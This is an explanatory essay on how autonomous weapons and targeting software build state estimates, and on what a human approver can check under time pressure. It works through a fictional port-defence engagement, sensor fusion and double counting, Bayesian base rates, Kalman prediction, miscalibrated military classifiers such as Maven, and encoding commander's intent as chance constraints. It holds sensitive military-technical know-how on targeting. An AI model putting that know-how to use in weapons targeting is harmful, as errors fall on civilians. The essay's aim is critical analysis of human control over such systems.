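# Human approval of autonomous weapons' state estimates under time pressure

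## State estimates, commander's intent and human approval

An automated weapon system uses force based on a state estimate, which is its best description of what an object is at present, where it is, how it is moving, and how uncertain each of these is. The system uses the estimate to compute a predicted state, a forecast of the world at a later moment, with or without a given action. Software that helps military staffs choose targets works in much the same way, though it may use weeks of photographs and intercepted messages, while an air-defence system uses a few seconds of radar data. Armed forces commonly require a person to approve the use of force at some point in this process. The value of that approval depends on what the person can check in the time available, since most of what they know about the target comes from the same computer that proposed it.

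### An engagement at a port

The engagement below is fictional, with round figures to keep the arithmetic simple.

A missile battery defends a port from which civilians are leaving the country by ferry. The battery's order begins with the commander's intent, which states the purpose of an operation and the desired end state, and guides subordinates when the plan fails. Here the intent is to keep the evacuation going until the last ferry has left. The order also contains rules of engagement, which specify when, where and against whom the battery may use force. These rules allow it to fire at any object that flies towards the port outside the civil air corridor, fails to answer a coded identification signal, and is labelled "hostile".

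1. At 0 seconds an object comes out from behind an island 30 km away, and the battery's radar picks up an echo.
2. More echoes arrive over the next ten seconds. The software joins them into a track, the record it keeps of one detected object as new readings come in, and works out a speed of 250 metres a second on a straight course for the port.
3. At 20 seconds, with the object 25 km out, the software gives the track an identification. An identification is the label on a track or a place, such as hostile, friendly, civilian or unknown. This one reads "hostile, 90%", with "cruise missile" as the probable type.
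4. The software projects the track forward. If nobody fires, the object reaches the port at 120 seconds. If the battery launches at 45 seconds an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres a second, the two meet at 60 seconds, 15 km out, which leaves room for a second shot if the first one misses.
5. At 25 seconds a proposal to fire appears on the screen, with a clock beside it.
6. The officer on duty has until 45 seconds to answer.

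The battery works by consent, so it fires only after the officer approves. Under a veto, it would fire at 45 seconds unless the officer stopped it first. Under advance authorisation, a commander would have approved such shots before the mission, within set limits of place, time and target type.

How far the officer should trust the "90%" depends on the system's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the system is well calibrated, nine in ten of the tracks it labels hostile at 90% are hostile. The officer cannot check the calibration in twenty seconds and has to know it beforehand from training and past records.

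People often rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, a tendency called automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms of it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the officer fires because the software labels the track "hostile", although the airport has just phoned about a business jet with a dead transponder. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine raised no alert. For example, the officer watches this one track and never notices a second object the software failed to flag. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people reject an output they should have followed. After a week of false alarms, the officer might dismiss a label that happens to be correct.

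### Three questions behind one answer

Before saying yes, the officer needs an answer to each of these:

- Is the estimate true?
- Will the shot have the predicted result?
- Is that result what the commander wants?

Whether an estimate counts as true depends partly on how much detail the decision requires. The U.S. Air Force doctrine publication *Counterair* describes three levels of identification: whether the object is friend, foe or neutral, what type of platform it is, and, as far as anyone can tell, what it intends to do. (This last level concerns the target's intent, not the commander's.) The description must be accurate enough "to support an engagement decision", so the standard varies with the decision. An officer may know enough to fire on an enemy aircraft without knowing the model. But to check the label, the officer needs evidence from outside the radar and software that produced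 it, such as a flight plan, a second sensor or the phone call from the airport.

A correct estimate can still lead to a wrong forecast. The missile may turn after the interceptor has left, the interceptor may miss, or the wreckage may land somewhere unexpected. Errors in the estimate also grow as the software projects them forward. If the measured speed is wrong by 10 metres a second at the 20-second mark, the object will be 400 metres from its predicted position at the 60-second mark. The officer needs one forecast for firing and another for holding fire, which would let something hit a port full of people at 120 seconds.

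Sensors cannot determine whether the result is what the commander wants. Suppose the object is a cruise missile, as labeled, and the interceptor will hit it where the software predicts. A ferry with 600 people aboard is crossing beneath that point, and the wreckage will fall on it. The rules of engagement permit the shot because their drafters considered aircraft but not ships. Although the estimate and the forecast are both accurate, the shot is contrary to the commander's intent, since the purpose of the operation was to get those people out. Launching ten seconds later would move the interception 2 km closer to the port, over empty water, but leave a smaller margin for a second shot. A commander who knew about the ferry would almost certainly accept the smaller margin.

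In another version of this case, there is no ferry, and the object is a crewed enemy bomber that the software has mistaken for a missile. The estimate is wrong about what the object is and whether anyone is aboard. Yet the shot stops an attack on the port and harms nobody the commander wanted to protect, and the commander would have ordered it even knowing all the facts. The officer was lucky, and the mistake still deserves a report, because missiles and bombers behave differently and the same confusion could make the next forecast badly wrong.

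The ferry case fits the US definition of an unintended engagement. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines this as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A weapon can therefore work exactly as designed and still produce an unintended engagement. The rules of engagement are supposed to prevent this. According to the U.S. Air Force, they should convey the intent of leaders and senior commanders unambiguously, without being so restrictive that the mission fails. But people write the rules in advance, and in this case they wrote them before anyone thought about where the ferries would be.

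American joint doctrine on air and missile threats, *JP 3-01*, similarly separates identification from the decision to attack. Its example is a high-priority target deep in enemy territory with friendly special forces close by. Identification establishes that those troops are there, and the leader of the attacking force then has to weigh their presence when deciding whether to bomb the target, even if it is certainly an enemy launcher.

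The 90% on the officer's screen applies only to the label. Suppose the label is right nine times in ten, the interception goes as predicted in nine out of ten of those cases, and the commander would want the result in nine out of ten of the cases that remain. All three conditions then hold about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). These figures are made up, and a shot can turn out well even when one of the conditions fails, as the bomber example shows. Still, an officer who reads "90%" as the chance that firing is right has misread it, and better radar would improve only the accuracy of the label.

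### Weapons that select targets and software that proposes them

The Department of Defense counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes systems that a supervisor can override. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) explain in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the surroundings trigger such a weapon, so the person who activates it does not know the specific target, or when and where it will apply force.

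A decision-support system is software that assembles information and proposes targets or actions for people to decide on; it cannot fire a weapon itself. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) lists three uses for it: descriptive (collecting and presenting data from many sources), predictive (finding patterns in past data and putting probabilities on future events) and prescriptive (recommending a course of action). The battery at the port does all three within 25 seconds. As long as the officer must consent to each shot, the battery is in effect a decision-support system with a launcher attached. The American classification calls it a semi-autonomous weapon, one that engages only targets an operator has selected. If the crew change the setting from consent to veto, the same hardware becomes a supervised autonomous weapon.

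So the category depends on how people use the equipment as well as on what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a real drone that can carry out a whole attack alone, but whose operator reportedly still makes the final decision on each target. The definitions may also change, because the White House has ordered a review of the directive that contains them.

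On the morning after the engagement, staff officers want to find the launcher that fired the missile. Decision-support software compares satellite pictures, intercepted radio traffic and vehicle movements, and lists forty buildings that might hide the launcher, with a warehouse at the top. An analyst has an hour to review the list. The analyst must judge whether the warehouse holds the launcher today or held one last week, whether a bomb would destroy it and leave the clinic next door standing, and whether the commander wants to crater a road that the evacuation buses use. The officer at the battery faced the same three kinds of question with a minute and a half to impact.

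They recur because in both settings a person approves a conclusion without having examined most of what went into it. Armed forces adopt these tools partly because, as Bode notes, they do not consider people alone suited to reviewing the amount of data that battlefield awareness now requires. That amount of data also prevents the reviewer from redoing the tools' work. The output tends to arrive without the context a person would need to understand human behaviour, such as why the vehicles keep stopping at that warehouse.

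The practical difficulty differs, however. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to answer the questions beforehand, for every situation the weapon might meet, including a ferry that sails off schedule. The analyst can consider the buildings one at a time, but the estimate may become outdated between the proposal and the strike, and an analyst with forty buildings to review may be tempted to agree quickly. Evidence about one setting therefore applies only partly to the other.

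Critics of both kinds of system often demand meaningful human control, meaning that people should have enough information, time and authority to determine how force is used, not just formally approve it. Bode warns that a person at the end of an automated process may supply only the appearance of control. The officer at the port has full authority but only twenty seconds to decide, and hasn't been told about the ferry. Most people would hesitate to call that meaningful control, but Just Security observes that there is no agreed test. The Department of Defense uses a looser phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no American rule requires a human in the loop, although officials like to cite one.

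### Why armed forces want speed

Much of the demand for speed comes from the enemy. An incoming missile limits the time available to decide, and at the port it comes 250 metres closer every second. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, leaving the drone to carry on alone or fail. Mobile launchers fire and drive off, and according to *JP 3-01* such targets can often be attacked for only a matter of minutes. There are also more tracks, images and possible targets than the available staff can work through, and Bode reports that the armed forces of Japan and the United Kingdom already struggle to recruit. In a speech on 30 September 2026 announcing a new command for autonomous warfare, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone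 capabilities*).

Faster approval leaves less room for scrutiny because every useful check takes time. A call to the airport might use up fifteen of the officer's twenty seconds and leave five for the ferries. If eight objects come out from behind the island together, the officer has two and a half seconds for each, enough to read a label but not to question it. But the U.S. Air Force warns that requiring approval from higher up can lengthen the decision cycle and teach people to wait for permission when they ought to act.

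Faster software could in principle give the officer more time to check its output. If the system had labelled the track at 10 seconds instead of 20, and made its proposal 10 seconds sooner, the officer would have had 30 seconds to decide. But commanders can instead use those 10 seconds to fire earlier, and there is a strong case for doing so if a second missile may be following the first.

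## How a weapon system builds and projects its picture of the world

The officer at the port has twenty seconds to check a label, a position and a forecast, all of which the battery's software has assembled from radar echoes. To use the time well, the officer needs to know where errors usually enter in the six steps between the echo and the screen.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
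| Detection | The raw signal of a sensor | Readings, each with a place and a time |
| Linking | New readings and existing tracks | Updated tracks, new tracks, closed tracks |
| Fusion | Tracks or reports from several sensors | One track with a combined uncertainty |
| Identification | Features of the track, and what is known about the area | A label with a probability |
| Prediction | The state estimate and a model of motion | A forecast with a larger uncertainty |
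| Display | The results of the other steps | Usually one symbol on a map |

Engineers first decide what the state contains. Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, sets two conditions. The state's present values, together with any control inputs, must be enough to work out how it will change, and the state must include every property the users care about. The battery's software held the missile's position and speed, which met the first condition for the missile, but it failed the second because it held nothing about the ferry.

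Li also distinguishes quantities that are uncertain from those the sensors cannot reveal at all. A car's speed is uncertain if its speedometer is poor, and cannot be inferred if the car has no motion sensor. A radar measures an aircraft's position with some error, but it cannot measure the pilot's intent. The flight path may hint at that intent, but many more echoes from the same path would add little information about it.

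### Detection

Every sensor picks up noise, so the software needs a threshold above which a signal counts as an object. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real objects. *Unsupervised LiDAR-Based Multi-UAV Detection and Tracking Under Extreme Sparsity* (Khosravi, Ventura and Basiri, 2026) measured this trade-off with a laser scanner on one small drone that watched another from 5 to 25 metres away. The target often returned only one or two points per scan. In the 628 scans where the target was visible, a strict setting detected it 21 times with no false alarms, while a permissive setting detected it 124 times with 45 false alarms.

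The best setting tested found the drone 318 times with 36 false alarms. It accepted sparse readings only if they matched other recent readings in place and time. These were hobby-sized drones at short range, so we can't infer much from these numbers about a missile battery. The method does carry over, but it adds a delay because the software has to wait for further scans before it can compare them. The battery at the port spent ten seconds doing this before it had a track.

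### Linking readings to a track

An echo does not identify the object that produced it. For each track, the software predicts where the object should be at the moment of the new reading and sets a region, called a gate, around that point. Only readings inside the gate can be assigned to the track. The software measures the distance in standard deviations, so a reading 300 m from the predicted point fits a track that is uncertain by 200 m but not one that is uncertain by 50 m. If the software underestimates a track's uncertainty, it will therefore reject readings that belong to the track.

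When two objects fly close together, a reading can fall inside both gates, leaving it unclear which object produced it. One remedy, which *Autonomous Angles-Only Multi-Target Tracking for Spacecraft Swarms* (2020) applies to satellites, is to keep several competing assignments until later readings fit one of them better. Another is soft association, which can let several readings contribute to the same track. *The Integrated Probabilistic Data Association Filter Adapted to Lie Groups* (2021) distinguishes this from hard association, which gives each track at most one new reading. When Khosravi and colleagues compared hard and soft association on simulated drones, soft association cut the average number of identity switches, in which a track jumps from one object to another, from 4.4 to 1.6. *Data-driven clustering and Bernoulli merging for the Poisson multi-Bernoulli mixture filter* (2022)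 describes the same difficulty in another family of trackers, whose hypotheses about different targets get mixed up after the targets meet and separate.

A switch matters for a weapon because the software attaches the label to the track. Suppose an airliner crosses the path of a missile that the software has labelled hostile. If the track jumps to the airliner, the airliner gets the hostile label and its "90%", even though no sensor has misread anything. Track and identification errors played a part when an Aegis cruiser shot down Iran Air flight 655 in 1988 and when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

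Tracks can also begin and end wrongly. Dense clutter (echoes from terrain, waves or buildings) starts many tracks where there is no target. According to *Deep Uncertainty-aware Tracking for Maneuvering Targets* (2024), conventional trackers link readings accurately while the object's motion fits their model, but tend to drop the track as soon as the object manoeuvres. The operator would then see a known threat disappear and an unlabelled object appear nearby, with no sign that they are the same object.

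### Combining sensors

Averaging position measurements from two radars reduces the error if the radars' errors are independent. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 50 m, the average has one of 50/√2, or about 35 m. If the second report comes from a data link that repeats the first radar's measurement, software that treats them as independent still calculates 35 m, but the true standard deviation is 50 m. *On Pooling-Based Track Fusion Strategies* (2024) traces the problem to information that both tracks share, which simple fusion counts twice.

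The damage grows with repetition. If the same reading arrives a hundred times, the software will report an uncertainty of 5 m. A new, independent reading with a 50 m error then gets a weight of 25/(25 + 2,500), about 1%. If the object is 300 m from where the software puts it, the new reading moves the estimate by only 3 m. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) calls this the overconfidence problem and notes that it arises in networks whose nodes pass information back and forth freely, the kind of network modern forces want.

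There are known cures, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives two. Each platform can send only what its own new readings have added, provided that all platforms agree on the estimate they started from. If nobody can guarantee that, the safe default is covariance intersection, which combines the two estimates with weights that add up to one:

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

P₁ and P₂ are the variances of the two estimates, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. Two estimates that are each uncertain by 50 m combine into one that is also uncertain by 50 m, whatever the weights, so agreement alone never reduces the calculated uncertainty. If the radars really were independent, the correct figure would be 35 m, and the method loses some accuracy.

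The staff officers looking for the launcher have the same problem with reports. Three messages may place it in the warehouse, but all three may come from one informant. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as head of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025) that telling combatants from non-combatants takes "layers" and that analysts always look for corroboration. Layers corroborate one another only if they are independent, and modern systems make this hard to see. His agency supplied image-recognition models for Project Maven, the Pentagon's main effort since 2017 to apply AI to intelligence and targeting. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the project's software platform drew on 179 data sources at the US command for the Middle East in 2024. An analyst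 can't count these sources as independent evidence without knowing which of them copy one another.

### Identification

To name the object, the software compares features such as speed, height, shape or the answer to a coded signal with what it has learned about each type. Bayes' rule combines this evidence with how common each type is:

P(hostile | flag) = P(flag | hostile) × P(hostile) ÷ P(flag)

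The vertical bar means "given that". The left side is the chance that a flagged track is hostile, which is what the officer wants to know. The first term on the right is instead the chance that the software flags a track if it is hostile.

If 2% of the tracks in a region are hostile, 1,000 tracks include 20 hostile ones and 980 harmless ones. A classifier that flags 95% of hostile tracks and 5% of harmless ones would flag 19 of the hostile tracks and 49 of the harmless ones. Of the 68 flagged tracks, about 28% would be hostile.

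A manufacturer could truthfully call this classifier 95% accurate, since it correctly classifies 95% of hostile tracks and 95% of harmless ones. But an officer who sees "95%" beside a flagged track will naturally read it as the chance that this object is hostile, when seven in ten such objects are harmless. The two numbers agree only if half of all tracks are hostile, which may be true on a test range but is very unlikely near a civil airport. A well-calibrated system already accounts for the share of tracks that are hostile, so the officer can read its figure as the chance that the object is hostile, as long as the mix of traffic stays the same. If the evacuation doubles the number of civil flights, the figure is out of date even though the classifier works as before.

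If a second sensor with the same error rates and independent errors also flags the track, the chance that it is hostile rises from 28% to 88%. If the second sensor only repeats the first one's label, the chance stays at 28%, but software that assumes the sensors' errors are independent will display 88%.

Bayes' rule also explains why decoys work. Evidence changes the probabilities of two labels only if it is more likely under one than the other. A good inflatable launcher looks the same to a camera as a real one, so the analyst needs evidence the decoy doesn't imitate, such as heat or radio traffic. Image classifiers also have a weakness that human eyes mostly lack. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, cite a case in which a person fooled one by wearing a printed picture. They warn that an opponent can download a public model and search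 it for such weaknesses, which are likely to remain after a developer retrains part of the model for military use.

### How accurate military target recognition has been

Few measurements are public. The clearest one on calibration concerns an experimental US Air Force program that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer, described in 2021. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor viewing at an angle. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost straight above. On the second task, it was right perhaps 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence.

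These are round figures that a general gave in a talk about one test, but a gap of 65 percentage points is hard to dismiss. He attributed it to a common problem, training data that did not resemble the new conditions. More suitable data is difficult to get because developers cannot photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle, as a car maker can photograph pedestrians. They partly make up for the shortage with artificial images. The advice to learn the system's calibration beforehand is therefore weaker for the officer at the port, since a record from last year's exercises holds only for similar conditions.

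The best-known accuracy figure is for Maven, which identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, against 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Bloomberg reported the figure in early 2024, and *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises the conditions. The training data came largely from deserts, and the success rate fell in other surroundings. The figure measures only how well the software recognised objects at that time. Because people reviewed the output, it does not mean that 40% of strikes planned with Maven hit the wrong thing. It also lacks a false-alarm rate, which is needed to work out how likely a marked object is to be a real target.

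Older figures differ. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80% for identifying people, vehicles and types of building in drone video, one week into the first combat trials in late 2017. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, says that the early detections were wrong more than half the time. Both could be true, for the same reason as in the 28% problem. Software may name four out of five vehicles correctly and still, over hours of empty scrubland, draw more boxes around bushes than around vehicles. The figures of 80% in 2017 and 60% in 2024 don't show a decline, since the places, sensors and probably the measures were different.

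Newer public figures mostly concern speed. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, reported that the delay in running Maven's models had improved by 80% in a year, and that his agency had accredited two models under a new scheme. He also said that the best way to judge a year's work in distinguishing combatants from non-combatants is to measure how quickly the software reaches its conclusion. Speed is a strange measure of that work, because a wrong label is no less harmful when it arrives sooner. Whitworth spoke of millions of detections a day, and if only 1% of one million were false, analysts would face 10,000 false detections daily. The models have probably improved since the 60% test, but neither the speed figure nor the accreditations show by how much, or how well the models perform outside deserts.

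### Prediction

Many trackers use some version of the Kalman filter, which alternates between two steps. It predicts the state at the next moment, and when a reading arrives it corrects the prediction, giving more weight to whichever of the two is less uncertain. The prediction step is:

x′ = F x

P′ = F P Fᵀ + Q

x is the state estimate, a list of positions and velocities. P is its covariance matrix, which gives the uncertainty in each entry and how their errors are correlated. F is the motion model, a matrix that projects the state forward in time, and Fᵀ is F with its rows and columns exchanged. Q adds uncertainty for whatever the motion model leaves out. The prime marks the forecast.

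For an object moving in a straight line at constant speed, the first equation just says that the new position is the old position plus velocity times elapsed time. The second is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the position is uncertain by 50 m and the velocity by 10 m/s (both standard deviations), the two errors are independent, and the object does not manoeuvre, so that Q is zero. After 20 seconds the uncertainty in position is

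√(50² + (20 × 10)²) = √42,500 ≈ 206 m

Over the 40 seconds between label and interception at the port, the error in the projected position grows to about 403 m. The velocity error alone would give 400 m, so a better position fix would hardly help, while a few more seconds of tracking would help a lot by improving the velocity estimate.

Most real targets can turn. Khosravi and colleagues treat manoeuvres as random accelerations that feed into Q. If the object might speed up or slow down at 2 m/s², about a fifth of the acceleration of gravity, for the whole 20 seconds, this adds an error of ½ × 2 × 20² = 400 m. Combined with the 206 m, this brings the uncertainty to 450 m. Software that assumes no manoeuvre will still report 206 m, and the officer cannot tell from the number that it rests on this assumption. The tracker built by Khosravi and colleagues runs three motion models side by side,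 for hovering, cruising and evasive flight, and gives more weight to whichever best fits the latest readings.

The choice of model depends on what the object is, so a wrong identification can make the forecast wrong too. Li gives the example of an object that was in Shanghai an hour ago. An aeroplane would now be somewhere in East Asia, or near Wuhan if it had been heading west. A hypersonic missile could be almost anywhere on Earth. An officer who doubts the identification therefore has reason to doubt the predicted path.

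A target list also contains a forecast, because it assumes that each building is still used as it was when somebody last looked. In the Kalman filter, Q makes the uncertainty grow with every second without a reading. A database entry that reads "barracks" has no such term unless someone adds it. If 3% of military buildings changed their use each year (an invented rate), a label that was certain ten years ago would now be right about 74% of the time, but the entry would look the same. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school hit by a missile at Minab on the first day of the 2026 war had been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* connects the strike with ageing target databases.

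### What the screen leaves out

By the end of the chain, the software holds a spread of possible positions, several possible labels with their probabilities, and a history of which sensor reported what and when, but the officer sees only a red symbol. The symbol marks a single point, although after 20 seconds without a reading the object may be anywhere in a zone about 800 m long (two standard deviations either way). If the software uses red for every track it flags, a track with a 28% chance of being hostile can have the same symbol as one with a 99% chance.

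Showing only the most likely answer also makes the picture jump. *Autonomous Angles-Only Multi-Target Tracking for Spacecraft Swarms* points out that a tracker with several hypotheses can present just the best track for each target, but that the output may become inconsistent as new data shift the probabilities. If the odds between two hypotheses move from 51–49 to 49–51, the display switches to a different track even though the evidence has barely changed. Between jumps the symbol looks steady, so the officer cannot tell that another hypothesis was nearly as likely.

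The Maven Smart System marks potential targets in live video with a yellow box. According to CSIS, a user can then pick a target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack in the same interface. This saves a lot of work that people used to do across eight or nine systems. But a box of one colour doesn't show how likely the label is to be right, so an analyst who wants to know has to look elsewhere. Kraus quotes an officer in Manson's book who described agreeing with the algorithm in a quick rhythm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

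A better display for the battery could restore most of what the symbol drops:

- an ellipse around the object that grows while no new readings arrive
- the rival labels, with a count in place of a percentage ("of 68 tracks flagged like this one, 19 were hostile")
- the origin of the evidence, such as "one radar, relayed twice" where the screen would otherwise list three sources
- the age of the last reading or, for a building, the date when a person last confirmed its use

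Feldman and colleagues make a related demand, that a system be able to indicate when its confidence is low. This is sensible, but it relies on the system's own estimate. The Air Force program would have indicated high confidence throughout, and a well-designed display of its 90% figure would have made matters worse. Source and age are more robust because they record where a reading came from and when, which stays true even when the classifier is badly calibrated. They would also take up little room on the screen.

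However, every addition takes time to read, and an officer with eight tracks and twenty seconds may ignore them all. So the ellipse and the counts should have to be shown to help in tests where crews work against a clock and some tracks have wrong labels. A useful trial would count both the wrong shots that crews approve and the right shots that they refuse or approve too late. A display that only makes people hesitate would reduce the first number and raise the second.

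## Turning a commander's intent into conditions that can be checked

A better display would show the officer at the port more about the object and its path, but the officer would still have only the order to go by in judging whether the commander would want the shot. A person can interpret an order, but software needs conditions it can compare with the values in its state estimate, and somebody has to write them before the battery switches on.

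### How armies state intent

American commanders write their intent as a short statement of purpose, key tasks and end state. The purpose is broader than the reason given in the mission, according to Small Wars Journal. As Armchair General quotes it, the Army's 2008 operations manual describes the end state through conditions concerning "the enemy, terrain, and civil considerations", and it called for the whole statement to be three to five sentences long. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent Defined* gives the example of destroying the enemy's radar at Objective Bravo so that it cannot give early warning of later air attacks. A short statement is easier to send by radio and to remember under extreme stress.

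The purpose of the task matters more than the task itself. Suppose a lieutenant reaches Objective Bravo and finds that the enemy has moved the radar. A lieutenant who knows the purpose will start looking for the radar, whereas the task alone would leave nothing more to do there.

Armies call this way of leading "mission command". *Mission command's asymmetric advantage through AI-driven data management* quotes the US Army's definition of it as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". The Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* lists seven principles: competence, trust, shared understanding, mission orders, commander's intent, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. There, General Townsend, then head of the Army's training command, says orders must be clear enough to carry out without continuous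 communication. He also admits that many soldiers find the idea of mission command confusing or insincere.

A weapon that has lost its radio link needs orders of this kind too. *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020) recommends all seven principles for weapons that select their own targets, and stresses trust. It cites a small survey of ground controllers who direct air strikes. The controllers considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, but those with more experience of drones were more willing to use them.

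Competence carries over to machines fairly well, since an army can test a weapon as it tests a recruit. Disciplined initiative is harder, because it means departing from the letter of an order when following it would defeat the order's purpose. A weapon that only compares sensor readings with stored limits can't detect when that is the case. Software built on a language model could take the commander's paragraph as input, but somebody would have to check its interpretation. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, expects orders for autonomous systems to spell out many more options and authorised decisions than orders for people, who need flexibility to do the job. She also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

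### One order, translated

The following order is invented. On the morning after the missile attack, the commander at the port sends a loitering munition into the hills behind the coast. This is a drone that circles over an area and dives onto a target it recognises. The hills block its radio link, so it will have to select targets alone. The order reads:

> Keep the evacuation going until the last ferry has left. Find and destroy the launchers in the hills that can reach the port. At the end, no launcher threatens the ferries, the coast road is open for the buses, and the villages along it are unharmed.

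The staff turn this into six conditions.

| Condition | Value | What the translation drops |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A box of 12 by 8 km, all of it at least 500 m from the coast road | A launcher just outside the box that can hit the port |
| Time | Thursday, 06:00 to 18:00 | The actual departure of the last ferry |
| Target type | Vehicles that match three known launcher models | Whether the launcher has any missiles left |
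| Minimum confidence | 95% for the label | What the object is if the label is wrong |
| Civilian risk | At most a 5% chance of a civilian within 100 m at impact | How many civilians, and what the strike would achieve |
| Abort | The target leaves the box, another vehicle comes within 100 m, or the camera fails | Any change that nobody listed |

The commander wants the port protected until the last ferry leaves, but the drone can check only the time. If its permission ends at 18:00 and the ferry leaves at 15:00, the drone may go on killing people for three hours after the commander's purpose has been achieved. If loading takes until 21:00, the permission runs out while the port still needs protection. Moving the limit to 21:00 would cover the late departure, but after a 15:00 departure the drone could go on killing for six hours instead of three.

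The confidence limit treats all errors alike, although a commander would feel very differently if the other 5% were farm lorries rather than enemy fuel trucks. The 500 m strip protects the road, but an enemy who learns of it will park launchers there.

The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* quotes Field Marshal Slim, who insisted that commanders word their intent themselves because it must dominate every action in the army. But staff officers and engineers write the limits that govern the drone, so the commander should at least read the right-hand column before agreeing to the middle one.

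One advantage of limits like these is that people can test them. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) collects 565 questions about risk from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. Each question can become a "shall statement" in a contract or a line on a commander's checklist. A contractor can demonstrate that a drone stays inside a set area, but nobody can test whether it "respects the commander's intent". One of the study's 13 categories covers the length and geographic extent of a mission, which should not exceed what the prior risk assessment covered. Limits on area and time therefore also keep the drone in conditions that somebody has examined.

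### The condition as a probability

The six limits amount to one requirement on the predicted state:

P(X ∈ A | data, strike) ≥ 1 − ε

X is the state at impact, and A is the set of states the commander accepts. The symbol ∈ means "lies in". The tolerance ε is the largest chance of an unacceptable result the commander will allow. Control engineers call this kind of requirement a chance constraint.

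Suppose the commander sets ε at 10%, so the probability must be at least 90%. The drone detects a vehicle driving parallel to the edge of the box, 300 m inside it, and needs 30 seconds to reach it. If the drone hits what it dives at, the result is acceptable when three things hold at impact:

- The vehicle is a launcher of a listed type. The software gives this 97%.
- The vehicle is still inside the box. Its speed towards the edge is uncertain by 5 m/s, which makes its position uncertain by 150 m after 30 seconds. The edge is two standard deviations away, so the probability is 97.7%.
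- No civilian is within 100 m. The software gives this 96%.

If the three conditions are independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.97 × 0.977 × 0.96, or about 91%, and the drone may strike.

Each of the three figures is above 95%, but the combined figure is not. A staff that requires 95% for each condition may still get less than 95% for all three together. If each condition has a probability of exactly 95%, the probability that all three hold can be as low as 85%, which happens when no two ever fail together.

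The forecast matters as much as the estimate. If the drone needed 60 seconds to reach the same vehicle, the position would be uncertain by 300 m, and the chance that the vehicle is still inside the box would fall to 84%. The combined probability would then be 78%, and the drone would have to hold its fire.

The commander must also decide whether the tolerance applies to each strike or to the whole mission. If each of twenty strikes had exactly a 90% chance of an acceptable result, two results would be unacceptable on average, and the chance of at least one would be 88%. To have a 90% chance that all twenty are acceptable, the commander would have to cut the tolerance from 10% to about 0.5% per strike. The drone would then have to pass up the vehicle in the example and probably most others.

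The formula also leaves out the result of holding fire. Suppose a launcher is raising its missile towards the port, and the chance of an acceptable outcome is 85% with a strike and 40% without one. The condition forbids the strike, although almost any commander would order it. Devitt makes a similar point about omissions, using the example of an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded ship and could help only by revealing its own position. A fuller check would compare the probability of an acceptable outcome with and without the strike.

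### Where the probability comes from

All the figures in this calculation come from the drone's own software, so the check adds no evidence about the target. If the drone's 97% were as wrong as the 90% from the experimental US Air Force program, and only 25% of such vehicles were launchers, the true chance of an acceptable result would be about 23%. The software would still calculate 91% and permit the strike.

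A decoy can have the same effect. In Devitt's example, a ground robot reports 95% confidence that an enemy truck is present when the enemy has only set up cardboard cut-outs of wheels.

The condition also cannot cover anything that the state estimate leaves out, as the battery's estimate left out the ferry. If the drone's software cannot represent people inside a house, it calculates as if the house were certainly empty.

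A person can correct for part of this before the launch by estimating the chance that the day's conditions differ from those in the tests. Suppose an officer sees fog in the hills and puts that chance at 10%. If the label is right 97% of the time in familiar conditions and 25% of the time in unfamiliar ones, the overall probability that it is right is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 25%, or about 90%. The combined figure then falls from 91% to 84%, which is too low to allow the strike. In this example, even a 2% chance of unfamiliar conditions would rule it out.

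The officer's 10% is a guess, but it draws on knowledge the software lacks, and the officer can take longer than twenty seconds to make it. Devitt cautions that it can be very hard to know in advance when a system's output will be untrustworthy.

### Advance control directives

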